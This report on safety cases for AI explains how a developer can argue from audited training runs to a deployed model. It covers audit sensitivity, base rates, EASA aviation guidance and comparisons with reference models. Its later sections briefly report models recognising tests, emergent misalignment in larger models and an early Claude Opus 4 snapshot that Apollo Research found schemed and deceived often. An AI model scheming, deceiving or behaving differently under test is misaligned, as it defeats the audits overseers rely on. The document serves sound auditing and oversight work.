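Underwriters who have no stable class of AI systems to compare with rely mainly on tests of the system itself. A developer that wants to rely on its other training runs has to argue from those runs to the deployed model. The full argument has six steps, where m is the number of runs the developer has audited:

1. None of the m audited runs had a certain dangerous property.
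2. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/m of all runs have it.
3. The deployed model is exchangeable with the audited runs.
4. The audit would have found the property in any run that had it.
5. Nothing known about the deployed model puts it in a group where the property is more common.
6. The remaining chance that the deployed model has the property is tolerable.

### How much a clean record shows

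A run is flawed if it has the property. The upper limits in the next table come from the formula for clean tests, (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, where p is now the share of flawed runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the share of flawed runs | Maximum chance of clean audits followed by a flawed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.03% |

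The last column follows from exchangeability alone. Suppose a developer trains 301 models, audits 300 of them, and deploys the remaining one only if all 300 are sound. The deployed model can be flawed only if it is the only flawed model of the 301. If the runs are exchangeable, a single flawed model is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the chance of deploying a flawed model is at most 1 in 301. Like other guarantees given in advance, this one can be misleading once the audit results are known. If only a tenth of such batches passed their audits, about 3% of the deployed models could be flawed.

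The record also has to be complete. A developer might audit 303 runs, find three flawed ones and report only the other 300. The reported runs support an upper limit of 1% on the rate of flawed runs, but the full record raises that limit to about 2.5%. Lee and colleagues propose a trusted registry of approved safety cases that would let oversight bodies compare systems and trace changes between versions. Also requiring developers to register each training run before it starts would make flawed runs harder to leave out.

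Runs that share a stage of training are not independent. Suppose the 300 audited models consist of 30 versions of each of ten base models, and the deployed model has a new base. If the flaw arises in pretraining and passes to every version, the developer has observed only ten independent draws, so the limit is 26% instead of 1%.

### Whether the deployed model belongs with the audited runs

The third step holds if the developer chose the deployed model at random from its training runs. It can fail badly if the developer kept the highest-scoring model, as the earlier examples of selection showed, and it also fails if engineers intervened only in the deployed model's run.

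Even a randomly chosen model may belong to a group with a higher rate of flaws. Suppose 1% of runs are flawed, 5% have a spike in training loss, and half of the flawed runs are among those with spikes. A model whose training loss spiked then has a 10% chance of being flawed, and one whose loss did not has about a 0.5% chance. A developer that knows a model's loss spiked can't use the overall figure of 1% for that model. An outside assessor would need the training log to check for a spike, because usually only the developer knows what happened during the run.

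No assessor can examine every feature of a run, so in practice the fifth step means checking for the warning signs that experience or theory suggests and finding none.

### Missed flaws and tolerable risk

If the audit detects only a share s of flawed runs, a run shows a flaw with probability sp. The clean record limits sp, so the limit on p is 1/s times as high:

p ≤ about 3/(s × m)

If 300 runs all pass an audit that catches half of all flawed runs, the result supports an upper limit of 2% on the rate of flawed runs. The limit is 10% if the audit catches only a tenth of flawed runs. An audit that catches none, as with the hidden fault of procedure C, gives no limit, however many runs the developer trains.

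The value of s also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of flawed models, testers could try it on 29 models known to be flawed and find the flaw in every one, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. To show at the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, they would need 299 models. Few natural examples may exist, so testers might have to plant the flaws themselves. They would then have to argue that planted flaws are no easier to find than natural ones.

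Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on how much harm a flaw would do. In the earlier example, where a flaw would do 10,000 times as much harm as a sound model does good, the chance of a flaw had to be below 1 in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 clean runs, even with a perfect audit. A limit that seems acceptable for one release may be too high for a company that releases many models. If each of 20 models independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 18%.

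### One full-scale run and many small ones

Few developers could afford 300 full-scale runs. Developers will usually train the largest model once and use smaller models for repeated experiments. The clean record and the 3/m limit can still be correct, but they apply only to the procedure that produced the small models.

The exchangeability step fails because a model's size may carry information about the outcome. The claim that nothing puts the deployed model in a worse group also fails, at least for flaws that are more common in large models, such as the emergent misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein found only in their larger models. The audit may also work less well, since a larger model may be better at recognising tests. Finally, a more capable model could do more harm with the same flaw, so a chance of that flaw that was tolerable for the small models might not be tolerable for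 the large one.

The developer could repair the argument by adding the premise that flaws are at most r times as common at full scale as among the small models. The limit then becomes about 3r/m. With r = 10, a limit of 1% would require 3,000 clean small runs.

Justifying a value for r is hard. The developer could measure how often flaws occur at several model sizes and extend the trend. If the true rate is about 1%, measuring it to within a factor of two takes roughly 800 runs at each size. A trend among small models can also miss a flaw that depends on an ability only larger models have.

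Another option is to repeat only the post-training on the full-size base model. If ten versions are all clean, that is strong evidence against a flaw that the base model passes on to nearly every version, but weak evidence against one that arises by chance in post-training, which could still affect up to 26% of versions.

### Why not audit the deployed model?

The fourth step might seem to make the other runs useless. If the audit reliably finds the flaw, the developer can run it on the deployed model and doesn't need the other runs. If the audit is unreliable, finding no flaw in the other runs shows little.

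How often a training procedure produces flawed models matters for some decisions made before there is a model to audit. Suppose a developer must choose between a procedure that produces flawed models 1% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Each run costs $300 million, and the developer will discard any model that fails an audit and train another. If the audit catches 90% of flaws and raises no false alarms, the expected cost of additional runs is about $3 million for the better procedure and $66 million for the worse one. The frequency matters even more if a flawed model could do harm during training, before anyone has audited it.

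Another answer is that few audits are perfect, and the base rate affects what a pass means. If b is the base rate and the audit raises no false alarms, then

chance of a flaw after a pass = b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + 1 − b)

| Share of flawed models the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a pass, base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
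| 99% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The dilemma describes the top and bottom rows. In the rows between them, what we can conclude from a pass depends heavily on which of the two base rates applies. An audit that catches 90% of flaws may be enough for a model from the better procedure but not for one from the worse procedure.

False alarms hardly change these figures, but they affect what a failed audit means. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and the audit catches 90% of flawed models but also flags 5% of sound ones. A model that passes still has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed, while one that fails has only about a 15% chance. Engineers who know this may be tempted to dismiss a failure as a false alarm, so a safety case should state in advance what will happen if a model fails.

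The same imperfect audit can help establish the base rate. If it catches 90% of flawed models and 300 sister runs pass, the upper limit on the base rate is 1.1%. If the deployed model also passes, its chance of being flawed is 0.11% at that limit. If only ten sister runs were audited and all passed, the upper limit would be 29%, and a deployed model that passed would have a 3.9% chance of being flawed at that limit.

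Whether sister runs are worth training depends on why the audit misses flaws. If it misses them at random, a second audit of the deployed model would probably find the flaw, and it costs much less than training another model. But the audit may miss a given flawed model every time, while catching most other flawed models from the same procedure. This could happen with a fixed set of test prompts, because safety-trained models from different pretraining runs fail on different prompts. Repeating the audit on the deployed model would then be pointless, but auditing sister runs would show whether the procedure tends to produce the flaw.

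If the audit misses a flaw in every model, sister runs won't reveal it either. The developer then needs other evidence, such as the record of older models after years of use.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to consider both training procedures and trained models in its guidance on machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them. It indicates what EASA is likely to expect from companies seeking approval, but it is not binding law.

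Objective LM-04 asks a company to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If G is the gap between a model's error in training and its error in operation, a bound has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

EASA explains that the probability covers possible training sets of a fixed size. As an example, it gives a limit based on the VC dimension d of the class of models and the number of training examples n:

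G < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With a million examples and a VC dimension of 10,000, which is small by modern standards, this limit is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA accepts that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. Until better limits exist, it suggests using limits that come from testing and don't depend on the model's complexity. These require a large test set in addition to the training data.

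Other objectives concern either the procedure or the model.

| Objective | What the company must do | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL | Show that training is reproducible | Training procedure |
| LM-11 | Analyse how stable the learning algorithm is | Training procedure |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on test data | Trained model |
| LM-12 | Check that small changes in the input do not upset the output | Trained model |
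| LM-13 | Check robustness in adverse conditions | Trained model |

For LM-11, the company considers what happens if the training data or the random initial weights change. For LM-12, it considers sensor noise and other disturbances in operation. A network could pass one check and fail the other. For example, a procedure might produce nearly the same network every time, but that network might react badly to a noisy sensor.

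Under Objective LM-14, the company should use the test data to verify the limit it promised on the gap. A test can show that the gap was smaller than ε for this model, but not that it would be smaller than ε for 95% of training sets. To support the second claim with 95% confidence, the company would need 59 independent training runs, all with a gap smaller than ε. It has little reason to do them if the test of its own model is precise enough.

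EASA (2026) later released Proposed Issue 03 for a ten-week consultation that ended on 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. EASA (2026) still described the draft as a proposal in a September conference paper.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the draft splits LM-04 into two objectives. The first concerns the limit a company can give before training. The second concerns what it can verify afterwards, and also covers what LM-14 covered. Christensen and colleagues think the limits from learning theory are still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks. Separating the objectives makes it clearer that good evidence about the finished model does not meet the first one.

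Evidence about the finished model can be complete for some small systems. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to replace large tables of advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They compared each network with the original table at every point on a grid of possible situations, and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. The system checks these stored corrections before it uses the network.

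| | Horizontal avoidance | Vertical avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Answers the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size with corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

A system that used only a table would need at least 4 GiB. Christensen and colleagues trained each horizontal network five times and kept the best, but this selection can't undermine the guarantee, because they checked every answer of the network they kept. Even an inaccurate network would give a correct system, though the system would need to store more corrections.

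The guarantee covers only the points on the grid. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point, and nobody has checked that the advice is right everywhere in between. These systems are also simplified, and covering the full range of flight conditions would take on the order of a billion situations for each horizontal network. A language model can't be checked this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

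Most networks therefore need a sample of test inputs that represents real use. In *MLEAP*, a two-year research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues looked for ways to check whether a sample does. They report that none of the methods they tried measured representativeness directly, and that all of them needed careful interpretation by experts. They also warn that some measures of a network's complexity are negatively correlated with how well it handles new data. A company that used such a measure to choose between networks could end up with the worse one.

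### Approving a design and approving an aircraft

Aviation has separate approvals for a design and for each aircraft built to it. A type certificate states that the design meets the safety requirements. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, for which an inspector checks that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) mentions that in Europe, EASA issues type certificates, while national authorities certify individual aircraft.

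A regulator can't approve a training procedure and then accept every network it produces, the way it can with an aircraft design. An aircraft design specifies the parts and how they fit together, so an inspector can compare the finished aircraft with the drawings. A training procedure doesn't specify what the weights should be. Even when the procedure is executed perfectly, two networks it produces can fail on different inputs.

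The trained weights are a better counterpart to the aircraft design. A computer can quickly check that a copy conforms to them by comparing the files. A network from a new training run is a new design, even if the procedure has not changed. The procedure is more like the manufacturer's design department, whose good methods are a reason for confidence in a new design, but the design still needs its own approval.

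EASA's guidance is consistent with this view. In the development process that Cima and colleagues describe, the company selects one trained model before it uses the test data. It may test several models on the same data only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees may no longer hold. EASA warns that if the company changes the model because of a disappointing test, the company may need a new, independent test set.

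The company must also account for changes after training. Engineers often remove some of a network's weights or store them less precisely so that it runs on smaller hardware. In Objective LM-06, EASA asks the company to assess how this affects the network's behaviour. For now, EASA will not accept a network that continues to learn in operation, since its weights would soon differ from the ones the company tested. Developers of language models face a similar problem if they audit the full network and then serve a compressed version.

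These concept papers are only a step towards binding rules. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Comparisons with an earlier model

Developers of general-purpose AI can also argue from a single earlier model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, allows this for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must already have found the risk from the reference model acceptable. The new model must not raise materially different risks or score higher on relevant benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and the developer must not know of any difference in the new model's design, behaviour or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. A model that meets these conditions needs less testing, and its developer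 may not have to bring in outside evaluators.

The condition about known differences is much like the fifth step of the argument from training runs. The benchmarks can reveal an increase in the capabilities they measure, but a hidden flaw that arose by chance in the new run might not affect the benchmark scores or anything else the developer knows about.

Lee and colleagues say that AI safety cases commonly argue by comparison because testers often have no definitive standard of correct behaviour. They warn that the baseline may be a person or an older system that nobody certified. In that case, showing that the new system is no worse than the baseline shows only that the risk has not increased.

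Doubts can also accumulate over a series of comparisons. If a developer is 98% sure that each model is no worse than the one before, then after five comparisons it can be only 90% sure that the latest model is no worse than the original, unless it has reason to think the doubts overlap. Comparing every release with the same fully assessed model avoids this, although later releases will resemble that model less as they change.

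A snapshot, a copy of the weights saved during training, is more closely related to the final model than an earlier release is. Anthropic used evidence from a snapshot in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic had since reduced through further training. Anthropic saw nothing comparable in its own tests of the final model, but it did not repeat Apollo's tests on that model.

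The bad result was useful because it revealed a problem that Anthropic could try to fix. But the further training meant that the snapshot and the final model were no longer exchangeable, so the result did not give the probability that the final model would behave the same way.

A good result on a snapshot can become outdated for the same reason. How quickly this happens depends on the property. In the experiments on repeated runs, changing the order of post-training examples hardly affected which prompts a model failed to refuse, but continuing reinforcement learning from one saved point could greatly change how often it admitted failure. If further training could change a property this much, a developer should repeat the test on the weights it releases, which takes far fewer resources than another training run.
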